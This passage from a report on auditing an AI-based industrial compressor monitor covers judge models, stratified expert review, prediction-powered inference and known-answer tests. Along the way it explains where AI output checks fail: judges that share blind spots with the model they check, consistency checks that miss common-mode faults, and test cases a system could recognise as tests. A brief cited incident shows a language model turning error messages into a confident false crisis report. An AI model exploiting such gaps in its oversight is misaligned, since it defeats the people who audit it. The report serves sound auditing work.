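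The reviewers' 79 additions suggest that text can contain errors nobody planted, although a second reviewer might not confirm all of them, since most notes had only one reviewer. If an auditor assumes that every message without a planted error is correct, a judge's detection of a real, unplanted error counts as a false alarm. The judge's specificity then looks too low, and the Rogan–Gladen correction underestimates the share of wrong messages. Chang and Zhu sensibly recommend keeping separate records of the planted errors, the judge's flags, the reviewers' verdicts on those flags, and the errors that reviewers find themselves.

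### Judges that are consistent

A judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be unreliable. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models check whether synthetic personnel texts followed their instructions, and repeated each check 90 times at temperature zero. Verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons were much less stable. When the models checked whether a performance review stayed within 200 words, on average only about 19% of a judge's runs gave its most common word count. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and pass the text both times.

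Shergadwala worries that such judges make up evidence for a verdict they would have given anyway. That may be true, but a rough count is enough if the text is far below the limit. The study measured how repeatable the verdicts were but did not establish how many were right. Its advice to leave counting and other exact rules to ordinary code seems sound either way, because code is cheaper and counts correctly.

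Judges may be more useful for comparing two models than for measuring the error rate of one. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, considered a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models without a labelled safety test in Norwegian. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor model plays a user and probes the candidate, and a judge model grades the conversation. They propose three checks of the tool itself, none of which needs labels:

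- The scores must separate a normal model from a copy whose refusals researchers have removed. With reliable auditors and judges, the AUROC was 0.89 to 1.00.
- The candidate must affect the scores more than the auditor or the judge does. On a measure of explained variance, the candidate scored 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25 (the shares overlap, so they don't add up to 1).
- The scores must settle when the test is repeated. For normal models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100 on average, and the average of nine runs by 0.9.

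The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the nine runs are a subset of the ten. With this much variation between runs, the overlap alone would produce a gap of about 0.9. The average of ten new runs would probably be nearly 3 points from the long-run value, which matters when candidates differ by only about 5 points.

The choice of judge also matters. The smallest judge gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the cases that GPT-5, the reference judge, graded as severe. The figure was about 10% for two larger local judges and 4% for GPT-5's own repeat grading. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than accuracy, since GPT-5's grades are not ground truth.

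Gautam and colleagues caution that such scores support only a comparison between models on a fixed set of scenarios with a fixed auditor and judge. The scores don't establish that the scenarios cover every hazard, that a model complies with the law, or that the judge's grades are correct.

A plant could use the same approach to compare two prompts for the invented monitor. It could first hide the sensor-health note from one version and confirm that the judge's score drops. A judge that scores both prompts too low by the same amount would still rank them correctly. But if the judge can't detect messages based on a drifted gauge, and one prompt produces more of them, the ranking could be wrong.

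### What happens when the checker gets new evidence

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a judge needs its own information. The researchers asked language models how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The models got each count by querying a service that the researchers had made faulty. For example, the service might ignore one condition and return a count that was too high, with no error message. This resembles an instrument whose sensor returns a believable but wrong reading, although the study involved no physical measurements.

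SilentGuard runs a metamorphic test while the service is in use. It sends extra queries and checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, the number of records that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A. Suppose 120 records meet A and 30 of them also meet B. A service that ignores B returns 120 for both "A and B" and "A but not B". These add up to 240 instead of 120, so at least one answer is wrong.

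The table gives averages for seven open models in runs with a fault.

| Who checked the count | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Judge without the extra queries, advice only | 71.7% | 16.3% | 11.9% |
| Judge without the extra queries, can block the count | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Judge with the extra queries, advice only | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% |
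| Judge with the extra queries, can block the count | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| SilentGuard, which blocks counts that fail | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

Without new evidence, the judge was nearly useless even when it could block answers, because a wrong count looks like a right one. When it had that evidence but could only advise, it flagged most faults. The models still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those flagged runs. An advisory judge in a plant might have the same problem if its warning goes back to the model that wrote the message. Newer models still need a check, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of faulty runs without one.

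SilentGuard achieved its low error rate mostly by withholding answers, and it rarely recovered the right count. That may be a good trade when the service is broken. Accuracy on runs without a fault stayed at 84.9%.

The check is also vulnerable to common-mode faults, because its extra queries go to the same service. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. One of these faults made the service count words that merely shared a stem with the search term. Because this happened in every query, the totals still added up and the check never detected the fault.

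The judge with the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of fault-free ones, and these measured rates can be used in the Rogan–Gladen correction. At those rates, the judge would flag 13.9% of even a perfect instrument's messages. If it flagged only 5% of the invented monitor's messages, the correction would give an impossible error rate of about −13%. The auditor would have to conclude that the judge's error rates had changed in the new setting and measure them again.

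### A language model that vets another model's diagnosis

*An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (Lopes, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to an industrial instrument. The language model receives a numerical summary of four pressure and temperature sensors, profiles of known faults and a proposed diagnosis, and decides whether the diagnosis is valid. In service, a separate classifier would propose the diagnosis. The test used recorded well data with known faults.

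| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis (149) | 100 | 49 |
| Wrong diagnosis (38) | 10 | 28 |

Of the 110 diagnoses that the model accepted, 91% were correct, compared with 80% of all proposed diagnoses. Acceptance raised the odds of a correct diagnosis from about 4:1 to 10:1, so the model did add some information. Its rejections would be hard to use, because if a classifier were right 95% of the time and the model kept the same error rates, only about one rejection in ten would involve a wrong diagnosis.

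Even this result seems optimistic, although Lopes and colleagues describe it as a conservative estimate. They picked the 38 wrong diagnoses at random from the other faults in the test, whereas a real classifier tends to confuse faults that look alike. Those mistakes would also be the hardest for a second model to spot.

The language model and the classifier also share the same four sensors and preprocessing. In this dataset, downhole gauges often stop reporting just as a fault begins, and the software may fill the gap with zeros. When the researchers hid a type of fault from the model and asked it to name the event, it often described a loss of telemetry. A classifier trained on the same data could also learn to recognise the gap instead of the fault, and the two would then agree because both had responded to missing data.

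### When a second source adds information

Whether a second source helps depends on what caused the first one's mistake. The table lists several reasons why the hypothetical monitor might report a damaged bearing as "normal".

| Cause of the wrong message | Second model, same record | Second accelerometer with its own cable | Particle counter in the oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread a correct record | Often catches it | Catches it if software checks the reading | Catches it if the damage sheds metal |
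| The sensor's mounting is loose | Repeats the error | Catches it | Catches it if the damage sheds metal |
| The cables of two compressors are swapped | Repeats the error | Catches it, unless both pairs are swapped | Catches it if the damage sheds metal |
| An engineer set the vibration limit too high | Probably repeats the error | Repeats the error if it uses the same limit | Catches it if the damage sheds metal |

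A second model is therefore useful for catching reading mistakes, as in the satellite tests, where comparing two models' answers exposed an omission. But even a very capable model can do little about a bad record. A source with its own connection to the machine may be more useful, even if it makes more mistakes overall.

The rate of agreement is a poor way to choose between such sources. A program that always prints "normal" would agree with the original invented monitor on 9,884 of its 10,000 messages, or 98.8%. It would contradict all 100 false alarms, so it would appear to catch 100 of the monitor's 104 errors. But it would also contradict the 16 true alarms and catch none of the 4 faults the monitor missed. An auditor should therefore ask how many false alarms and how many missed faults the second source catches, and how many correct messages it would overturn.

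Those counts require cases in which someone has established the truth independently. A second source can reduce how many of these cases a plant needs. For example, an auditor can combine a judge's scores on many messages with expert labels on a few. The plant will still need some of these cases, because agreement between two sources never reveals the errors they share.

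## How should live outputs be sampled for expert review?

Agreement between imperfect checkers can't reveal the errors they share, so someone who understands the machine has to examine some of the messages. Suppose the plant's vibration analysts have time to read 600 of the invented monitor's 10,000 messages each month. They can estimate the error rate for all 10,000 only if their sample includes randomly drawn ordinary messages as well as suspicious ones. Reading only the suspicious messages leads to the same partial verification bias as opening only the machines that set off an alarm.

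### Setting up the review

1. Define the unit. It can be a single message or an episode, meaning all consecutive messages about one condition on one machine.
2. Define an error in writing before anyone reads a message. For the invented monitor, an error is a wrong figure, a verdict that the evidence record contradicts, or advice that the plant's procedures forbid.
3. Log every output together with its evidence record, the model version and the prompt.
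4. Sort the messages into groups, called strata, by whether something has flagged them and how much harm a mistake could do.
5. Let software draw messages at random within each stratum.
6. Have two analysts review them independently, without seeing the model's verdict first.
7. Weight the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its share of all messages.

The log should include messages that an automatic check blocked, first answers that the software replaced after a retry, and times when a message was due but never appeared. It should store the evidence record exactly as the model received it, because a trend recomputed a week later may include readings the model never had.

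In the example, the flagged stratum holds messages that failed an automatic check, varied between repeated runs or were flagged by a judge model. The high-consequence stratum holds the remaining messages that report a fault, were produced during a start-up or tell the crew that work can wait. The third stratum holds everything else, mostly "normal" messages.

Drawing messages at random matters more than the exact choice of strata. Suppose the analysts pick 600 of 10,000 messages by hand and find 43 errors. The total number of wrong messages could be anything from 43 to 9,443, because the 9,400 unread messages could all be right or all be wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive limits of this kind in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* and distinguish them from the much narrower intervals that random sampling allows.

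### What an analyst can judge from the record

| Question about a message | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Does it report the readings correctly? | The evidence record |
| Does the diagnosis fit the spectrum and the trend? | The evidence record, though experts may disagree |
| Do the plant's procedures allow the advice? | The record and the procedures |
| Does the sensor measure what its label claims? | A tap test or a second sensor |
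| Is the bearing damaged? | An inspection, or an oil sample if the damage sheds metal |
| Would the old bearing have lasted until the next stop? | Nobody can establish this once the crew has replaced it |

The review form needs a third option besides "right" and "wrong", for messages that analysts can't judge from the record. If they have to guess, they will probably mark most of these as right, and the estimated error rate will be too low.

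For some of the randomly drawn messages, including "normal" ones, someone should also physically check the machine. A technician with a handheld vibration meter can do this within a day or so, before the machine's condition changes much. The check can reveal a loose mounting or swapped cables but may miss early damage, which only an inspection would find. Waiting for planned overhauls gives better labels, but the sample is no longer random because machines due for an overhaul are older than the rest.

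### Hiding the verdict and comparing reviewers

An analyst who reads "normal" before looking at the spectrum may search for reasons to agree. So the analyst should first receive only the evidence record and write down a verdict. The software then shows the message, and the analyst grades its figures, reasoning and advice. Mixing the strata also helps, because the analyst then can't tell which messages were flagged.

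*Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes a blinded review of this kind, although its subject is research publications. An automated pipeline had labelled 19,405 records, and a human reviewer who could see the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons checked 1,000 of them.

Two reviewers are useful because the amount of disagreement shows how far to trust the labels. Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare, for the same reason that accuracy is. Suppose each of two analysts marks 6 of the same 300 messages as wrong, and 3 of these are the same messages. They agree on 294 of 300, or 98%, but of the 9 messages that either of them marked as wrong, they agree on only 3. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

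kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Where about half the cases are positive, the same 98% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.96. The analysts should discuss the messages they disagree on, or ask a third person to decide, but the auditor should keep the analysts' original verdicts. Even perfect agreement doesn't rule out a common-mode error, since both analysts read the same record.

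### Weighting the results back to all messages

| Stratum | Messages | Reviewed | Errors found | Each reviewed message represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| High-consequence | 800 | 200 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Other | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 43 | | 190 |

The weighted estimate is 190 errors in 10,000 messages, or 1.9%. Without weights, 43 errors in 600 reviews would give 7.2%, nearly four times as much, because the analysts deliberately read many suspicious messages. If they had read only the 200 flagged messages, they would have found about 60 of the 190 errors. Nearly half of the errors are in the stratum that looks safest, because it is so large.

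The 190 can't be compared with the 104 wrong verdicts in the first example of the monitor, because the 190 includes wrong figures and forbidden advice but leaves out faults that the record doesn't show.

The ordinary formula for the variance of a stratified estimate adds up the contributions of the strata. If a stratum has *N* messages, of which the analysts review *n* and find a share *p* wrong, then

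variance of the estimated number of errors = sum over strata of N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/n

This gives a 95% interval of 190 ± 103 errors, or 0.9% to 2.9%. About 94% of the variance comes from the largest stratum, where one more or one fewer error in the sample changes the estimate by 30. The formula is unreliable when a stratum has only three known errors. Exact limits for 3 errors in 300 are 0.2% and 2.9%, so that stratum could contain from 19 to 260 errors. Combining the exact limits for all three strata gives roughly 110 to 360 errors, or 1.1% to 3.6%.

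Choi and colleagues also give a bound that requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. For these numbers, the bound gives 1.9% plus or minus 7.1 percentage points, which is too wide to help when errors are rare.

The analysts could divide their 600 reviews differently. The table assumes the error rates of the example.

| Reviews of flagged, high-consequence and other messages | Errors they would expect to find | Margin around 190 |
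|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200 (equal) | 72 | ±124 |
| 12, 48, 540 (in proportion to size) | 11 | ±101 |
| 100, 200, 300 (the example) | 43 | ±103 |
| 47, 90, 463 (best for precision) | 23 | ±89 |

The example's allocation seems a good choice because it is almost as precise as the proportional one and finds about four times as many errors, which the engineers can study and fix. An equal split finds even more errors but is less precise. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of 8,000 multiple-choice answers from GPT-5.5, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the estimate's typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they divided the labels equally and 2.5 when they divided them in proportion.

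The last row uses Neyman allocation, which assigns more reviews to strata that are large and have variable results. It requires guessing the error rates before the reviews are done. *CleanScore* (2026) recommends using pilot data to fix the allocation before the main audit, so that the audit's results can't influence it.

### When the analysts find no errors

Suppose the 300 reviews in the largest stratum had turned up nothing. The estimate for that stratum would be zero, but the true number could still be considerable. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper 95% limit is

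p = 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this calculation, called the rule of three, to surgeons who report operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. With 300 clean reviews, the limit is 1%, or 90 wrong messages among the 9,000. To lower it to 0.1%, the analysts would need about 3,000 clean reviews. At 300 a month, that would take ten months, and nobody could change the model or its prompt during that time.

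The limit applies only to errors that the reviewers could have found. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report with zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers found no errors in 300 cases but saw only the evidence record, that result puts no limit on how often the sensor missed damage. If technicians also physically checked 30 of the machines and found no missed faults, the limit on the rate of missed faults is about 10%.

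Messages are also less independent than they appear. The invented monitor writes about 14 an hour, and consecutive messages about one bearing are nearly copies of each other. A random draw still gives a fair picture of the month it came from. But correlation matters if the analysts save time by reading whole shifts, or if they want to predict the next month. If the messages come in clusters of average size *m*, and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same cluster, then

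effective number of reviews = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose the 300 reviews cover 30 shifts with ten messages each. If the correlation within a shift is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent reviews, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 5.5%. If the messages in each shift are either all right or all wrong, the 300 reviews are equivalent to only 30, and the limit is 10%.

When there are no errors, an auditor can't estimate the correlation from the data. In *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) found no adverse events related to treatment in 10,249 dental treatments of 2,424 children, so they calculated the limit for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The formula above gives a limit of about 0.03% if all treatments were independent and 0.12% if each child counted only once. An auditor who doesn't know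 the correlation can also calculate the limit for several values and report the whole range.

Checking results repeatedly also raises the chance of finding a misleadingly good sample. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, a sample of 300 messages has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. Over twelve monthly samples, the chance that at least one contains no errors is 45%, and a plant that publicised only that month would overstate the system's accuracy. An analyst who keeps reading until 300 messages in a row have no errors has about an 80% chance of succeeding within 3,000 reviews. The auditor should therefore fix the sample size in advance and report every month's result. If reviews have to stop early or shift towards new problems, the auditor needs methods designed for that, because the ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid.

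### Combining a judge with expert labels

A judge model can read all 10,000 messages, while the experts read a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. It starts with the judge's average over all messages and corrects it with the difference between judge and experts on a random sample:

share of wrong messages = judge's flag rate on all messages − (judge's flag rate on the sample − experts' error rate on the sample)

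The judge in the previous section flagged 5% of the invented monitor's messages when 2.6% were wrong. Suppose experts label a simple random sample of 600 messages and find errors in 3% of them, while the judge flags 6% of the same sample. The estimated error rate is 5% − (6% − 3%) = 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is correct on average, however poor the judge is. Unlike the correction for a judge's flag rate, it doesn't require separate figures for the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

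Being correct on average doesn't make it precise. This judge's false flags outnumber the wrong messages, so the correction adds a lot of noise. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence with a weight λ:

share of wrong messages = experts' error rate on the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on all messages − judge's flag rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The best λ for this judge is about 0.4, which gives 3% + 0.4 × (5% − 6%) = 2.6%. The margins below follow from the judge's error rates.

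| Method, with 600 expert labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | ±1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.4 | ±1.1 points |

The unweighted version is worse than ignoring the judge. The weighted version is worth about 250 extra expert reviews, which is useful but does not replace the experts. In practice the auditor also has to estimate λ, and Choi and colleagues warn that this can add considerable uncertainty when there are few labels. If the sample is stratified, the auditor has to calculate within each stratum and then weight the results. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests assigning fewer human reviews to strata where the judge predicts human ratings well.

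Some judges don't save expert time. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to the multiple-choice questions. They then calculated how many human labels it would take to correct for each judge's errors by measuring its sensitivity and specificity. Using a judge took fewer labels than a direct audit in only 6 of 56 pairs, and in none when the questions included images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time but would have needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit. By the same formula, the invented monitor's judge would need about twice as many.

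Experts must also label outputs from the model in service. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge no better than chance, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In this case study, reusing one set of labels for both models made the better one look worse. A plant that replaces its model should therefore collect new labels, even if it keeps the same judge.

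### How the audit sample changes a judge's precision

A judge's precision also depends on which messages the auditor uses to test it. On all 10,000 messages, the invented monitor's judge has a precision of 42%. If it had the same error rates in the flagged stratum, where 30% of the messages are wrong, its precision would be 92%.

In practice the error rates change as well, because suspicious messages are often harder to judge. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in models' answers about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a judge model scored the rest. Crayton tested the scorer on a sample with many difficult answers and on a balanced one.

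| Follow-up prompt to the model | Precision on difficult answers | Precision on the balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to reconsider | 67% | 96% |
| Appeal to authority | 63% | 97% |
| None (first answer) | 68% | 79% |

The balanced sample had only 48 answers per prompt, so the intervals are wide (the 96% figure has an interval of 80% to 99%). The reference labels also came from another language model, so "precision" here means agreement with that model, not with the truth. Still, the difference is large enough to show that an auditor can't test a judge on difficult messages and apply the result to all traffic. Difficult cases are still worth collecting to find weaknesses, as long as the auditor keeps them out of the estimate.

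A scorer that performs well overall can also distort a comparison between two prompts. The scorer had an F1 of 0.92 on the balanced sample, but it wrongly flagged between 3% and 33% of acceptable answers, depending on the prompt. By its labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with the neutral prompt. By the reference model's labels for the same answers, the increase was 2.3 points, which could be chance. A plant comparing two prompts for its monitor should have analysts read the messages that both prompts produce from the same evidence records.

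### Which patterns in the errors are real?

After the review, engineers will want to know where the 43 errors occur. They might suspect start-ups, one make of sensor or records with long maintenance notes. If they test enough suspicions, one will look right by chance.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for this problem:

1. Write a list of yes/no properties, such as "the machine was starting up", before looking at the errors.
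2. Divide the reviewed cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
3. In the discovery set, calculate the difference in error rate between cases with and without each property.
4. Shuffle the yes/no values among the cases many times and recalculate. The shuffled properties, called decoys, show how large a difference chance can produce.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which the expected number of chance findings is at most 10% of the properties that pass.
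6. Report a property only if the holdout set shows a difference in the same direction of at least ten percentage points.

In one test of JANUS, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions that required finding a code in linked tables. Its error rate was 65% when the answer took a long chain of lookups and 7.5% otherwise. JANUS confirmed this pattern, four related ones and one in the opposite direction. On two public benchmarks, it confirmed none of the proposed properties.

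With samples of this size, finding nothing is only weak evidence that no pattern exists. In simulations with 115 to 160 cases, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Its detection rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points or more. JANUS also doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of false findings. When no real pattern existed, it reported at least one in 2.6% to 8.5% of simulated audits. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical correction, did so in about 1.5% when used with the same holdout check. Both methods found the same six patterns in the lookup test, so a plant could reasonably use Benjamini–Hochberg.

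The procedure's ten-point minimum would be too high for the invented monitor, because it would exclude an important rise in errors from 1% to 5% during start-up. The software should also shuffle only within each stratum. Otherwise any property that is common among flagged messages will seem to cause errors, because analysts found most of the errors in those messages. If neighbouring messages are similar, the software should shuffle whole episodes.

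### Reading ordinary messages

A list of properties can't include a problem that nobody has thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 such failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. All were silent, meaning the system failed while its automatic indicators showed no problem. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In one case, error messages got into the data for a nightly summary, and the language model turned them into a confident report of a crisis at the company Hugging Face.

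The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks, but a person reading the output found about 70% of the failures. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have prevented none of them, although checks added afterwards would have blocked 13 from recurring. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would.

The 70% is no guide to what a reader would catch in a plant, because the study covers one system that isn't an industrial instrument, with one unusually attentive operator. The comparison also favours the reader, because the study excluded any failure that the tests caught. An AI model helped write both the incident reports and the paper, and no independent person classified the failures.

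Wu's reader knew things that weren't in the text, for example that yesterday's analysis should have arrived or that a summary was shallower than usual. That knowledge may explain why the result differs from the audit of Apple's model, where features visible to a reader hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. An operator who knows the compressor has a similar advantage, and might notice that the messages about A describe a machine under heavy load when A has been idle since morning.

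It would therefore be worth having someone who knows the plant read a day's messages each week without a checklist. The auditor should log any errors this person finds but leave them out of the 1.9%, because those messages weren't drawn at random. If the reader finds a new kind of error, the auditor can add it to the definition of an error for the next month's sample.

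## How can known answers test a working instrument and show that it has changed?

Analysts can't find damage that the evidence records don't show, and physical checks of randomly chosen machines rarely turn up a real fault. A plant can partly make up for these limits with known-answer cases, which are inputs whose true state the auditor knows because someone produced, recorded or simulated them for the test. The plant can use these cases to measure how often the instrument recognises the faults in the test, and repeating them regularly can also reveal that the instrument has changed.

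### Where a known answer enters the chain

The bump test is a simple version of this test for portable gas detectors. A worker briefly exposes the detector to gas above its alarm limit and checks that the alarm goes off. The Chemical Engineer's *Do The Bump (Test)* advises taking the detector out of service if any sensor fails to respond. A 2010 industry statement, quoted in ISHN's *The daily bump test*, asks for a bump test or calibration check before each day's use. Data from the manufacturer Industrial Scientific on more than 27,000 instruments, reported in HSM's *Bump testing portable gas detectors*, suggest that three in every 1,000 detectors in daily use would fail.

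The faults a test gas can reveal depend on where it enters the instrument. HSE's *Failure to detect dangerous gas/vapour due to incorrect specification of sample tube*, a safety alert from the British regulator, describes a detector that drew air through a tube. Flammable vapour stuck to the inside of the tube and never reached the sensor, so hot work went ahead and an explosion killed someone. A test gas applied directly to the sensor would not have revealed the problem.

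For the invented compressor monitor, the plant has five sources of known answers.

| Source | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A small shaker on the bearing housing | Mounting, sensor, cable, software and model | A shaker doesn't vibrate like a damaged bearing |
| A recording from a bearing that a crew later found damaged | Software and model | Mounting, sensor and cable |
| A simulated fault added to a healthy recording | Software and model | The same, and the fault may be unrealistic |
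| An error planted in the evidence record | Model only | Everything before the model |
| The condition found at overhaul | The whole chain, on real wear | Faults that the crew has already repaired |

To simulate a fault, an engineer uses the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed to calculate how often a damaged spot would be struck. Software then adds short, fading vibrations to a healthy recording at that rate, with a strength that represents early or severe damage. For a planted error, the known answer is the action the model should take, such as abstaining when the auditor has marked the sensor as bad.

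A technician can test only a few machines a day with a shaker, but software can run thousands of altered records overnight. The plant probably needs both, because good results on altered records are no evidence that the sensors still work.

### Hidden failures between tests

Safety engineers have a method for deciding how often to test. The compressor's hard-wired trip might fail without any sign until somebody needs it, so engineers perform proof tests, which look for hidden dangerous failures at fixed intervals. In Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, the basic calculation assumes that a failure begins, on average, halfway between two tests. If λ is the rate of hidden failures and *T* is the test interval, then for small values of λT

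average chance that the function is not working = λT/2

Real tests don't reveal every failure. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists several reasons. Some components can't be tested without destroying them or exposing workers to danger, for example, and others can't be tested normally while the process is running. If a test reveals a share *c* of the hidden failures at interval *T₁*, and a full inspection reveals the rest at interval *T₂*, then

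average chance = c × λT₁/2 + (1 − c) × λT₂/2

Green and Bell give the example of a component that is tested once a year and has an average of one hidden failure per 10 million hours. If the test reveals every failure, the average chance that the component is in a failed state at any given time is 0.044%. Averaged over ten years without a full inspection, the chance is 0.083% if the test reveals 90% of failures and 0.24% if it reveals half.

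Suppose the invented monitor's sensor, mounting or cable develops a hidden failure once in 20 years on average. A quarterly test feeds a signal into the cable and reveals 60% of such failures, and the crew finds the rest at an overhaul every four years. The monitor would then have a hidden failure about 4.4% of the time, and failures that the quarterly test can't reveal would account for 4 percentage points of that. Running the same test every week would therefore hardly help, but having a technician test the monitor with a shaker would help much more, because the shaker also tests the mounting.

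### What 47 out of 50 means

Suppose the auditor injects 50 compressor faults and the monitor recognises 47. Its recognition rate is 94%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 83.5% to 98.7%. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for any difference between injected and real faults.

| Injected damage | Recognised | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
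| Moderate | 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| Early | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

If 60% of the plant's real faults are at an early stage, the instrument can be expected to recognise 82% of all faults, not 94%. Even the 82% depends on simulated early damage being as hard to recognise as real early damage. The auditor should therefore publish the result for each kind of fault and choose the mix of faults before running the test.

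A program that always reported a fault would recognise all 50, so the test also needs healthy cases. The best choice is probably recordings made shortly before a crew opened a bearing and found no damage.

### Do the test cases resemble real faults?

Airports have injected cases with known answers into live work for many years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the security officer (called a screener) finds it. Although it tests people rather than language models, it has produced one of the largest bodies of evidence on whether injected cases predict real performance.

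In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones. Projected images are therefore more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

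The researchers also found that it took about 100 projected images per screener to tell good screeners from weaker ones with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Over the four years, the number needed grew to 189 because scores rose until nearly everyone was close to the maximum. A plant comparing two versions of its monitor would have the same difficulty telling them apart if both recognised 49 of 50 easy faults.

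Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether scores rose because screeners had improved or because the screeners had become familiar with the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The invented monitor's model won't remember old test cases by itself, but engineers who adjust the prompt after each test may gradually fit it to those cases. The auditor should withhold some cases from the engineers and regularly replace the easy ones. The earlier study *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommended a large library of representative items.

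Some injected cases are easy to recognise as tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 projected images. The item looked artificial in about one image in six, for example because it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found badly aligned items more easily. The researchers estimate that without these items the miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

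The effect could be larger for a machine. A simulated bearing fault may repeat at perfectly regular intervals, whereas the rollers in a real bearing slip slightly. An injected record may also lack a maintenance history or have a suspiciously round timestamp. Evaluators can check for such clues by mixing injected records with records of real faults and testing whether an analyst or a simple classifier can tell them apart. If either can, the monitor's model might be responding to the same clues.

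*LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) also suggests caution about results on artificial errors. It covers industrial sensor readings that are biased or out of date but still look plausible. A language model first describes, from plant documents, how each variable is measured. A small numerical program then uses other suitable sensors to correct a suspicious reading before a forecasting model receives it. Forecast errors fell by 80.3% on average when the researchers corrupted the readings themselves, but by 30.7% in tests on real data. A plant that had seen only the first figure would have expected too much, although the two figures aren't quite comparable, because deliberate corruption creates a large error that the program can then remove.

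### Hiding the test

Laboratories try to avoid recognisable tests too. In proficiency testing, an outside organiser sends many laboratories samples whose content it knows. Staff who recognise such a sample may handle it more carefully than usual, so a sample disguised as a customer's better reflects routine work.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a good example of a blinded test, although its subject is medicine. The language model, GPT-6 Astra, was the auditor, and the systems it audited were numerical models that predict death or disability after a stroke. Liu and Yang trained eight such models on data from a clinical trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Each copy either underestimated the risk for one group of patients, reversed the effect of a risk factor or added an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary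 point. Astra could send patient data to a model and receive predictions, but could not look inside it.

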